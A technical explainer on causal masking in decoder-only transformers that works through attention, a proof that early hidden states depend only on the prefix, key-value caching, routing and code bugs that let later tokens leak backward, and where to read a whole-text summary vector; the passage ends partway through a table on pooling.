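# Causal masking and what early positions in decoder-only transformers can represent

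## How decoder-only and encoder transformers read a text

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word, and updates those lists through a series of layers. Most chatbots run on a decoder-only transformer, which has a causal mask, a rule that lets the numbers for a word depend only on that word and the text before it. A bidirectional encoder is a very similar network without this mask, so the numbers for every word depend on the whole text. The numbers that a decoder-only transformer computes for the opening of a text therefore cannot reflect how the text ends. This matters to anyone who wants to read a fact about a whole text, such as its topic or its final verdict, from the network's internal state.

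### Tokens, positions and hidden states

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The encoder BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists about 262,000 for a recent family of open models. A token's place in the sequence is its position. In "The bank was muddy", if each word is one token, "bank" is at position 2.

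The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, designed for machine translation, which used vectors of 512 numbers. Attention without a mask ignores word order, so this transformer adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs one vector per position, so the number of vectors stays the same. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The smaller BERT model, which has 12 layers, turns a four-token text into 48 hidden states of 768 numbers each. In a model that writes text, one more calculation converts the last layer's hidden state at each position into the probability that each token in the vocabulary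 comes next.

### One attention step

Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions. It first multiplies each position's hidden state by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents the information to retrieve for that position, the key represents what the position can be matched on, and the value represents the content it passes along.

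To update position *i*, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position *j*. The result is a score, high where query and key point the same way. It divides the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. Then it applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights. The output for position *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

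$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In practice the network does this for all positions at once. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

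where $M$ is the mask, a table of numbers added to the scores. A bidirectional encoder has zeros everywhere in $M$, so the term drops out. (The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there for the sake of training. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where it hardly responds to small changes, which makes learning slow.)

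Suppose that "bank" has scaled scores of 1, 2, 0 and 3 against the keys of "The", "bank", "was" and "muddy". The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.09, 0.24, 0.03 and 0.64. Nearly two thirds of the output at "bank" then comes from "muddy", the only word in the sentence that suggests a riverside rather than a lender.

A real layer runs several such steps in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices, and combines their results. The 2017 design had eight heads per layer. In a decoder-only model, all heads use the same mask.

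### The causal mask

A decoder-only transformer sets the entries of $M$ to minus infinity where position *j* comes after position *i*, and to zero elsewhere. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, later positions get a weight of exactly zero, and the softmax divides the full weight among the remaining positions. In the example, "bank" now gives a weight of 0.27 to "The", 0.73 to itself, and zero to "muddy", however well the key for "muddy" matches.

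For the whole sentence the permitted reads form a triangle. Each row shows what one position can read:

| Decoder-only | The | bank | was | muddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | yes | no | no | no |
| **bank** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **was** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **muddy** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In a bidirectional encoder the table is full:

| Bidirectional encoder | The | bank | was | muddy |
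|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **bank** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **was** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **muddy** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last rows are identical, and the first rows differ most. Under the causal mask, "The", at position 1, can attend only to itself, however long the text is.

The other parts of a layer work on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention, which the mask restricts in every layer. The largest of these parts is a feed-forward network, which multiplies a position's vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. Vaswani and colleagues applied the same network to every position. The remaining operations add a layer's input back to its output and rescale the numbers within a single vector.

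### Why language models use the mask

The mask makes training cheap. A language model learns by next-token prediction: developers show it real text and adjust its matrices so that each actual next token becomes more probable. Formally, it learns to assign a text the probability

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

which is a product of one prediction per token. During training the whole text is already there, and the network processes all positions in parallel. Position 2 has to predict "was", and "was" sits right next to it at position 3. Without a mask, the network could simply copy the answer across and would learn nothing useful. With the mask in place, a single pass over 2,048 tokens yields about 2,048 honest predictions, each made from the preceding text alone.

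Devlin and colleagues wanted every position in BERT to use context from both sides, but noted that each word could then indirectly "see itself", so they changed the task. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a blank marker, and trained the network to recover the originals. The network therefore has only about one token in seven to predict. This task is called "masked language modeling", a name that often causes confusion because it refers to hiding tokens in the input, not to the causal mask.

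Transformer designs differ in how much training signal they get from the same text. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same 1.6 trillion tokens. The decoder-only models had to predict all of them. For the encoder-decoder models, the researchers split each 2,048-token sequence in half and used the first half only as input, which left 0.8 trillion tokens to predict. The decoder-only models made better use of large amounts of compute, and the researchers thought the denser training signal might be the reason.

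Causal masking also saves computation during generation. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. To compute the attention output at the newest position, a layer needs that position's query and the keys and values of all positions so far. Earlier positions cannot attend to the new token, so their keys and values do not change, and the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. It does not need to keep old queries because only the current query enters the formula for the current output (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026).

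Caching keys and values does not work in a bidirectional encoder. Adding "muddy" to "The bank was" changes the hidden states of all three earlier words, so any keys and values stored above the first layer are out of date. Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) calculated the extra computation in *ENTP*. With a cache, the work for one more token grows in proportion to *n*, the length of the text so far. Without one, the network has to reprocess the whole text at each step, and the work per token grows with *n*². The totals for a complete text grow with *n*² and *n*³ respectively. At a thousand tokens, the next token takes roughly a thousand query-key comparisons per head and layer with a cache, and a million without one.

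Ewer and colleagues trained encoders to predict the next token this way, giving the network only the text so far and starting afresh for each prediction. Their models had no causal mask and never had access to the answer, so next-token prediction does not require the mask. The mask makes the process faster, and working without it at the scale of a commercial chatbot would take an enormous amount of extra computation.

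The cache takes up more memory with every token. Google DeepMind reports that for the largest Gemma 4 model, which has 31 billion parameters, the cache takes up 1.1 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, after several measures to shrink it. For example, in five out of every six layers, a position can read only a window of recent tokens. In those layers, the triangle in the table above narrows to a band along the diagonal.

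When a user sends a prompt, the model first processes all of it in a single pass, called prefill, and fills the cache. The mask still applies during prefill, even though the full prompt is available and there is no answer to hide. The model therefore computes the hidden states of the first words without using the rest of the prompt.

### The main families of transformer

The original transformer of 2017 was an encoder-decoder. Its encoder reads the source sentence without a mask. Its decoder generates the translation under a causal mask, and each decoder layer has an extra attention step that reads the encoder's final output. The best-known language model of this type is T5, which Google researchers presented in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Encoder-decoders are still being developed, and *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes one that also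 takes images as input.

Decoder-only models appeared in January 2018, when Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) removed the encoder in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. They joined the source documents and the target article into one long sequence, with a separator token between them, and trained the decoder to predict the whole sequence. This nearly halved the number of parameters and allowed longer inputs. Their encoder-decoder could not learn at 2,000 input tokens, while the decoder-only version kept improving up to 4,000, where the hardware ran out of memory. OpenAI's first GPT model, also from 2018, has the same basic design.

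BERT followed in October 2018 and is the standard example of an encoder-only model. Devlin and colleagues made its smaller version the same size as GPT to compare the two, and described the architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention masking. People use such encoders to classify texts, find names or answers in them, and compare them, usually without generating any text. For judgements about a text as a whole, BERT has an extra classification token at the front, where a decoder-only model could not make use of one.

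Prefix models have a single stack of layers, like GPT, but drop the mask over the prompt and keep it for the text that the model writes. If "The bank" is the prompt and "was muddy" the continuation, the only change to the triangular table is that "The" can now read "bank". The T5 researchers tested this design alongside the others. A few months earlier, *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2019) described a single transformer trained on several tasks with different masks, including a full table, a triangle and the prefix pattern. All the tasks used the same matrices, which shows that these families differ in little besides the mask.

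Today's chatbots are mostly decoder-only. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to the success of the GPT models and don't see it as proof that encoder-decoders are worse. The architecture has changed considerably since 2018, but most of the changes keep the left-to-right order. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed published designs of models that generate text token by token and classed 17 of the 27 from 2026 as hybrids. Some hybrids alternate between short-range and long-range attention. Others replace some attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running summary of fixed size from each token to the next. These recurrent layers are also causal, as *dQwen3.5* (2026) notes, so an early position in a hybrid chatbot has no more access to later text than one in GPT.

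Some models that generate text don't use a strictly causal mask. Masked diffusion language models start from a text full of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. In the basic version, every position can read every other, so the ordinary key-value cache doesn't work. Many newer ones therefore work through the text in blocks, which are 32 tokens long in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026). Each position can read everything in its own block but nothing in later blocks. Some chatbots that accept pictures also relax the mask locally. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the tokens of an image in Gemma 3 can all read one another, but they can't read a question that the user types after the image.

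## Why later text never reaches an earlier position

The causal mask stops a position from attending to later positions within one attention step. Later text also can't reach an earlier position through the dozens of layers in a large model. Information often travels through these layers in stages, as when "was" attends to "bank" in one layer and "muddy" attends to "was" in the next, but it never moves to an earlier position. At every layer, the hidden state at a position is a function of its prefix alone, meaning all tokens up to and including that position. This is the causal constraint, and it can be proved in a few lines.

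### The proof

Let $x_1,\ldots,x_T$ be the tokens and $h_t^{(\ell)}$ the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, where layer 0 means the vectors that enter the first layer. The claim is that $h_t^{(\ell)}$ depends only on $x_1,\ldots,x_t$ for every position and layer.

At layer 0 this is plainly true, because the vector at position *t* depends only on the token $x_t$ and the number *t*.

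Now suppose the claim holds after layer $\ell$. In the next layer, attention at position *t* uses the query from that position and the keys and values from positions 1 to *t*, because the mask gives later positions a weight of zero. By assumption, the state at each of these positions depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the attention output at *t* depends only on $x_1,\ldots,x_t$. The feed-forward network and the layer's other operations act on each position separately. The claim therefore also holds after layer $\ell+1$ and, by induction, after every layer.

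*Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) has the same argument in terms of sets: the union of a series of growing prefixes is just the longest one. Ewer and colleagues wrote the result as an equation. If $\mathcal{D}(x_1,\ldots,x_n)_i$ is the output of a decoder-only transformer at position *i*, then

$$\mathcal{D}(x_1,\ldots,x_n)_i = \mathcal{D}(x_1,\ldots,x_i)_i$$

Running the model on the first *i* tokens gives the same result at position *i* as running it on the whole text.

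The mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens also drop out of the total that the softmax divides by. Suppose a programmer instead computed the softmax over the whole sentence and then set the weights of later words to zero. In the earlier example, "bank" would give weights of 0.09 to "The" and 0.24 to itself. If the score for "muddy" fell from 3 to 0, those weights would rise to 0.22 and 0.61. The state at "bank" would then depend on "muddy" even though "bank" gave it no weight.

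### Why a bigger model does not help

Adding layers lengthens the chains along which information can travel, but every link in a chain runs from a position to itself or to a later one. No sequence of such steps ends further left than it began. Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, gives a general rule for working out which inputs can affect a state. Let $P_\ell(t)$ be the set of positions that position *t* can read in layer $\ell$, itself included, and $S_\ell(t)$ the set of input positions that can affect its state after that layer. Before the first layer, $S_0(t)$ contains only *t*. Each layer then adds whatever could already affect the positions it reads:

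$$S_\ell(t) = \bigcup_{j \in P_\ell(t)} S_{\ell-1}(j)$$

Under a causal mask, each layer computes the state at position *t* from the previous layer's states at positions up to *t*. Those states depend only on tokens up to *t*, so the new state does too, whatever the model's weights are. Training determines which of the permitted paths the model uses, but it cannot add a path that the mask rules out. Extra heads follow the same mask, and wider hidden states only make room for more detail about the prefix.

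Adding layers never gives a position access to later text, but with windowed attention it lets a position use information from further back. If each layer attends only to the *w* most recent positions, including the current one, then *L* layers reach *L*(*w* − 1) positions back. With a window of 128 and 20 layers, that is 2,540 positions.

Yang also measured what happens when a mask leaves no path between two positions. He trained a 20-layer model with 205 million parameters in which each position could attend only to earlier positions within its own block of 128 tokens. The model had to pick, from four candidates, a token that had appeared earlier in the text. Each question came in four versions, with a different candidate correct each time. When the token was in an earlier block, the model scored exactly 25% over 1,280 sets of four, because it could not distinguish the versions and so gave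 the same answer to all four, which was correct for only one. The mask in this experiment hid earlier text, but the same argument applies to later text.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose a text has three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 4. Each position attends equally to every position it can read, and we ignore the rest of the layer. With the causal mask, the first state is 1, the second is the average of 1 and 2, and the third is the average of all three numbers. Without the mask, every state is the average of all three.

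Now change the last token from 4 to 10 and run two layers each time:

| | Last token is 4 | Last token is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal mask, layer 1** | 1, 1.5, 2.33 | 1, 1.5, 4.33 |
| **Causal mask, layer 2** | 1, 1.25, 1.61 | 1, 1.25, 2.28 |
| **No mask, layer 1** | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 4.33, 4.33, 4.33 |
| **No mask, layer 2** | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 4.33, 4.33, 4.33 |

With the mask, changing the ending from 4 to 10 changes only the third state. The second layer changes the second state from 1.5 to 1.25, because it averages 1 and 1.5, but the result is the same with either ending. Adding more layers would not make the first two states depend on the ending. Without the mask, the new ending affects all three positions in the first layer.

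Real attention weights are unequal and depend on the text. At position 2, however, they depend only on the query at position 2 and the keys at positions 1 and 2, none of which involve the third token. (The identical states in the unmasked rows are an effect of the equal weights. In a real encoder, each position has its own query and also keeps its own input, so the states differ.)

### What an early state can tell about later text

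The constraint can also be put in terms of information. Conditional mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another to someone who already knows a third. For a decoder-only transformer with fixed weights,

$$I\left(h_t^{(\ell)};\; x_{t+1},\ldots,x_T \,\middle|\, x_1,\ldots,x_t\right) = 0$$

The prefix fully determines the hidden state at a position, so that state carries no information about later text beyond what the prefix provides. Ok and Lee (2026) derive this in *Lost in the Prompt Order* for multiple-choice prompts that put the answer options before the passage, to help explain why models do worse on them.

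The condition "given the prefix" is essential because language is predictable, so someone who hasn't seen the prefix can usually learn something about later text from a hidden state. After "Thank", the next word is often "you", and the state at "Thank" may well contain that prediction. But anyone who has seen the word "Thank" can make the same prediction, and the state would be identical if the next word turned out to be "goodness".

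Causal masking sets a hard limit on any method that reads hidden states. "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was robbed" have the same states at their first three positions, in every layer. No classifier that receives only those states can tell the two sentences apart, regardless of its size or how much training data it had. If half the texts in a collection continue one way and half the other, its accuracy will be 50%.

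The same limit applies when the model writes the later text itself. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the probabilities the network computes. The states at the prompt help set those probabilities, so they influence the answer, but they don't reflect which tokens were drawn. As Ok and Lee describe it, later tokens can read earlier states but cannot update them.

### Why the key-value cache works

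The causal constraint keeps a key-value cache valid. New text cannot change an earlier hidden state, so it cannot change the key and value that a layer computes from that state.

In the three-number example, adding a fourth token with the value 5 leaves the masked first-layer states at 1, 1.5 and 2.33. The new token's state is 3, the average of all four tokens. The second layer needs only these four states to compute its own new state, which is 1.96, the same as in a full recomputation. Without the mask, the new token changes all the first-layer states to 3. A program that reused the stored values of 2.33 for the first three positions would get 2.5 at the new position in the second layer instead of the correct 3.

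Two prompts that begin with the same tokens can also share the cache for those tokens. A company that puts the same page of instructions at the start of every conversation can process that page once and reuse the result for all its users, because the stored states don't depend on any user's question.

### How to check a model

Anyone who can run an open model can test the constraint by running it on "The bank" and on "The bank was muddy", then comparing the hidden states at the first two positions after every layer. In exact arithmetic they would be equal. In practice they may differ slightly, because the computer rounds after each operation and may add numbers in a different order when the input length changes.

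In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the rounding problem by comparing sequences of the same length. They take a random sequence of 48 tokens, make a copy that differs only in the last token, and run both with the cache turned off. For each layer, they record the largest difference between the two runs at the first 47 positions. In eight public models with between 129 million and 2.7 billion parameters, the difference was exactly zero in every layer. A full scan of the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2 took half a second or less on an ordinary processor.

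A result of zero is informative only if the test would have caught a leak. To check this, Kim and colleagues planted faults that let later tokens affect earlier states in the same eight models. They tried eight kinds of fault at three depths, for a total of 192 cases, and the test identified the right layer every time. Reading the attention masks in the code, which they call the usual check, found none of the faults because they were outside the masks.

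Three models from the Falcon-H1 family seemed to pass the test, but they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for every input. It therefore helps to check that the state at the changed token does change.

Rounding does affect other versions of the test. When Kim and colleagues compared SmolLM2's output with and without the cache, the results differed by up to 0.000185, although the model had no leak. The planted faults caused differences of around 10, which are easy to distinguish from rounding. For less clear cases, the researchers add increasing amounts of random noise to a later token's vector. If information is leaking, the effect on earlier positions grows with the noise. In two models with suspicious differences of about 0.00001, the differences stayed near that level even at the largest noise setting, and the researchers attributed them to rounding.

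### What later tokens change during training

The causal constraint can sound false because, in training, the error at a late token changes how the model computes its states at early positions.

The training program measures the loss, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Predicting "muddy" relies on attention to "bank", so part of the gradient comes from the computation at "bank". The weight update may make the state at "bank" more useful for predicting later words.

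Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate out this influence. They treat the model as if it had a separate copy of its weights for each position. If $\theta_i$ is the copy at position *i* and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position *j*, the gradient for the shared weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

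The terms with *j* greater than *i* are the effect of later errors on earlier computation.

These terms change the weights, which are the same for every text. After the update, the model still computes its state at "bank" from "The bank" alone, but with slightly different weights. If the training data contain a passage many times, the model may memorise it, and a state near the beginning may then encode a prediction of the rest. A new text that starts the same way but ends differently would produce the same state and the same prediction.

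Wu and colleagues then tested how much models gain from these terms. They trained some models normally and others "myopically", with the terms for later losses removed. In their first, artificial task, each input was a list of random numbers. At some positions the right answer was the current number, and at others it was the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers *x*. Computing sin(10*x*) for the current number doesn't help at its own position but saves work at later ones. Normally trained two-layer transformers did compute it, and their error was below 0.1. The myopic models had errors of about 1 or more, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

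On ordinary English the gain was much smaller. A normally trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for a myopic one and 5.33 for one that could not use earlier positions at all. So most of the information in early states that helped later positions was a by-product of predicting the next word. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in tests of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so larger models seem to do more computation in advance, though still without access to the text that follows.

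### Models that break the rule

The proof assumes that information moves between positions only through attention, and that the mask stops each position from attending to any later one. Some models that generate text from left to right fail at least one of these conditions.

The clearest case is expert-choice routing, which some mixture-of-experts models use. These models replace the feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router scores how well each token suits each expert. Usually each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. This is causal, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) points out, because the choice depends only on the token's own hidden state. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole sequence or from a batch of sequences. That gives all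 experts the same amount of work, but whether an expert picks a token now also depends on the other tokens' scores.

Suppose an expert selects the two highest-scoring of four tokens, and the scores are 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. It selects the first and second. If a different last token scores 0.9, the expert selects the second and fourth instead. The token at position 4 has then changed the hidden state at position 1, even though the attention mask is intact.

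At DeepSeek, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information could leak this way. If a token uses *K* experts on average and this is a fraction *R* of all the experts, the assignments in one layer can carry more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. With 2 experts out of 16, that is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits, so there would be ample room to pass on the next token.

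*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect later tokens to pass back less information. A token gets a place with an expert if its score reaches the expert's cutoff, the lowest score that still gets in. Later tokens can affect this only by moving the cutoff, so they can pass back at most the number of bits needed to store it. Wang and colleagues' example has 16 experts in each of nine layers, so there are 144 cutoffs, which take 4,608 bits if each is stored in 32. That is 9 bits per token if the experts choose from 512 tokens at a time, and about half a bit if they choose from 8,192.

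Wang and colleagues' experiment fits this estimate. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model and varied how many tokens the experts chose from. With 512 tokens, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. With 2,048 or 8,192, there was no such drop. The drop at 512 also mostly disappeared when they shuffled the tokens before dividing them into groups, so that a token no longer competed with its neighbours. The model had evidently learned to use the leak, at least when the groups were small.

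Such a model has a problem when it generates text, because the later tokens it relied on in training don't exist yet. Sun and colleagues give each expert a fixed cutoff, estimated during training as a running average over past batches. A token's assignment then depends on its own score and a number set in advance, which restores the causal constraint. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, this method reached a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.621 for expert-choice routing over large batches and 2.687 for routing in which each token picks its own experts. Sun and colleagues also list Mixture-of-Depths, in which some tokens skip parts of the network, among the uses of expert-choice selection. It too needs a substitute rule at generation time, such as a small predictor of which tokens would have been chosen.

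The total length of a text can also leak into early positions. Many models use rotary embedding, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position. Microsoft's Phi-3 models for long texts have two sets of scaling factors for these angles, one for texts of up to about 4,096 tokens and one for longer texts. In the thread *clarification on the usage of `short_factor` and `long_factor`?*, a Microsoft developer told a user named J22 that the code chooses between them according to the current length. J22 pointed out in another thread, *Continue the discussion*, that with 5,000 tokens the code also uses the long factors for the first 4,096. The hidden states near the start therefore depend on whether the text passes the limit, which gives them one bit of information about its length but none about the later content.

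Even so, that one bit makes the cache wrong if a text grows past the limit while the model is writing it, because the stored keys have the wrong angles. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, works around this by using the long factors from the start, even for short texts, if the maximum length in the settings is above the limit. A comment in its *phi3 long rope scaled rope* code gives this reason. The program warns users that the workaround makes the model somewhat worse on short texts.

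Relaxed masks for images, as in Gemma 3, are a milder exception. Yang's rule still applies, but the cutoff for an image token is the end of the image instead of the token's own position. The state at an image's first token therefore depends on the whole image, but not on any text after it.

Finally, a programming error can let later text affect earlier positions even when the model's design is causal. Kim and colleagues found such an error in the Hugging Face Transformers code for two hybrid models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. The recurrent layers in these models divide a text into chunks and pass a summary from each chunk to the next. The code summed over the wrong dimension of a table, so the summary at the start of a chunk could include material from that chunk and later ones. In a 512-token text, changing the token at position 400 altered Zamba2's output from position 256 onwards, where the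 second chunk begins. The first test, with 48 tokens, could not have detected this because the whole text fit into one chunk.

Replacing the faulty lines brought the difference back to exactly zero in both models. The fault affects the version of the code that runs when certain optional GPU programs are missing. Kim and colleagues could not test the faster version, so it is unclear whether it has the same fault. This kind of leak is easy to overlook because access to some of the later text makes next-token prediction easier and can raise test scores.

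## Where a summary of the whole text can be read out

Many uses of a language model require one vector for a whole text. A spam filter has to classify an email as spam or not, and a search engine can find documents by comparing one vector per document with one for the query. A transformer produces a hidden state at each position, so developers have to pick one or combine several. Every position in a bidirectional encoder can attend to the whole text, but causal masking means that only the last position can in a decoder-only transformer. For decoder-only models, developers therefore moved the summary from the start of the text to the end.

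### BERT's classification token

Devlin and colleagues put a classification token in front of every text that BERT reads. The token is at position 1 (position 0 in zero-indexed code), and its hidden state after the last layer serves as the summary of the text.

BERT's classification token has no content of its own. Its starting vector is the same for every text, so its first-layer query is too, but the other tokens' keys vary with the text. For "The bank was muddy", the first layer compares this query with the keys of all five tokens, including the classification token itself, and gives the classification token a weighted sum of their values. Each of these values describes only one token and its position. By the second layer, the states at "bank" and "muddy" already contain information from the rest of the sentence, so the classification token receives information that reflects context. The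 smaller BERT model repeats this process over 12 layers.

Attention gives the classification token access to the text, but training determines what information its state holds. BERT's main training task, recovering hidden words, doesn't require a prediction at this position, but its second task, next-sentence prediction, does. The input contains two passages. Half the time the second passage follows the first in the source text, and otherwise it comes from somewhere else in the training data. A small classifier must distinguish the two cases using only the token's final state. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this is possible because attention lets that one state encode both passages. BERT learned to do this with 97% to 98% accuracy.

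To use BERT for a particular task, developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples. If $C$ is the final state of the classification token and there are $K$ possible labels, the probabilities of the labels are

$$p = \text{softmax}(CW^\top)$$

where $W$ is a new matrix with $K$ rows. With three labels and states of 768 numbers, that adds only 2,304 numbers to the model. Fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT's other weights as well, so the whole network learns to send the relevant information to position 1.

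Fine-tuning alone can achieve most of this. Devlin and colleagues also trained a BERT without next-sentence prediction and fine-tuned it in the same way. It judged the sentiment of film reviews with 92.6% accuracy, against 92.7% for the full version. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 83.9% against 84.4%. Accuracy fell more, from 88.4% to 84.9%, on a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

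Without fine-tuning, the state of BERT's [CLS] token is a poor sentence vector. Devlin and colleagues warn about this in a footnote and attribute it to training the token's state for next-sentence prediction. That task probably rewards detecting that two passages are about different things, but it doesn't require similar sentences to have similar vectors.

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, measured how poorly BERT's classification token summarizes a sentence. They used seven datasets in which people had rated how similar two sentences are. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then checked how well the ranking by cosine matched the ranking by human rating, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The classification token scored 29.2. The average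 of all BERT's output states scored 54.8, still below the 61.3 for averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word the same vector in every context.

The vectors did contain the information, however. When Reimers and Gurevych trained a simple classifier on them for seven tasks, such as recognising sentiment, the classification token reached an average of 84.7%, the averaged states 84.9% and GloVe 81.5%. They explain that cosine similarity treats all the entries of a vector equally, while a classifier can learn to give more weight to the useful ones. They then fine-tuned BERT on labelled sentence pairs so that cosine similarity would reflect meaning. After fine-tuning, the choice of read-out made little difference. On one similarity benchmark, the classification token scored 79.8 and the average 80.8.

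The two kinds of vector can still be very different. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared them in several BERT-family models and found them quite dissimilar in all but RoBERTa. In DeBERTa and Electra they were almost at right angles, which may mean that the classification token stores a different type of information from the word states.

### The same token at the start of a causal model

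If a developer follows BERT and puts a classification token before the text in a decoder-only model, the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself. Each attention head has a single score to put through the softmax, so the weight is 1 and the output is the token's own value vector. At each layer, the token's hidden state is therefore the same for every text.

Even after fine-tuning, a classifier that reads this state can learn only how common each label is. With three equally common labels, it is right a third of the time. The state is even less useful as a sentence vector, because any two texts have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

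Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT and kept the causal mask during fine-tuning. It scored 82.1% on MNLI, which has three labels. That score alone shows that its classifier can't have relied on a token at position 1, because the mask prevents that token from attending to the rest of the text.

### Moving the summary to the end

The first GPT model, which came out a few months before BERT, already had its summary at the end. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, first trained it to predict the next token. For fine-tuning they added a start token and an end token to each text, and the paper's diagram labels the end token "Extract". If the whole input has $m$ tokens, the classifier uses the last layer's state at position $m$:

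$$P(y \mid x_1,\ldots,x_m) = \text{softmax}(h_m W_y)$$

GPT classifies a text with the same calculation as BERT, but uses the state at the last position instead of the first. Devlin and colleagues point out that BERT also includes its classification token in pre-training, while GPT introduces its token only at fine-tuning. The vector for GPT's token therefore starts out random, and the model has to learn from the labelled examples what information to collect at that position.

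In a causal model it also matters which of two texts comes first. To test whether one sentence follows from another, Radford and colleagues put the premise first, then a separator, then the hypothesis, so the states in the hypothesis can draw on the premise but not the other way around. Some pairs have no natural order, such as two questions being compared for the same meaning. For these they ran the model on both orders and added the two final states.

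BART (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) is an encoder-decoder, and for classification it receives the same text in both its encoder and its decoder. The classifier reads the decoder's state at an extra token. The paper compares this token to BERT's, but places it at the end so that it "can attend to decoder states from the complete input".

Putting the readout token at the end was less important for BART than for GPT. BART's decoder also reads the encoder's output, so even a token at the start of the decoder would have had some access to the end of the text. The large BART model scored 89.9% on MNLI, and RoBERTa, an encoder trained on the same data, scored 90.2%. Reading the answer from a causal decoder evidently lowered accuracy only slightly here, though an unmasked encoder had already processed the text.

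The three-number example from the previous section shows what the move achieves. The text is again 1, 2, 4, and each position attends equally to everything it can read. Now add a summary token whose starting value is 0, either before the text or after it. These are its values after one and two layers, with the original ending and with the 4 changed to 10:

| Summary token | Ending 4, layers 1 and 2 | Ending 10, layers 1 and 2 |
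|---|---|---|
| **Encoder, at the start** | 1.75, 1.75 | 3.25, 3.25 |
| **Causal model, at the start** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Causal model, at the end** | 1.75, 1.65 | 3.25, 2.52 |

When the summary token is at the start of the causal model's input, its value stays at 0 whatever text follows. When it is at the end, its value matches the encoder's after one layer. The two values differ after the second layer, because the causal model's token then averages states from earlier positions, which the model computed without using the end of the text.

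### Pooling the states of a causal model

Researchers use the word pooling for any method of turning many hidden states into one vector. Last-token pooling takes the state at the last token of the text. A variant appends an end token, as GPT does, and takes the state there. Mean pooling averages the states at all positions. A weighted mean does the same but counts later positions more, commonly in proportion to their position:

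$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \text{weighted mean} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{i}{1+2+\cdots+n}\, h_i$$

In a causal model, the state at position *i* can reflect *i* of the *n* tokens. For a text of ten tokens, this gives:

| Read-out | Positions that contribute | Share of the text each can read | Average share, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
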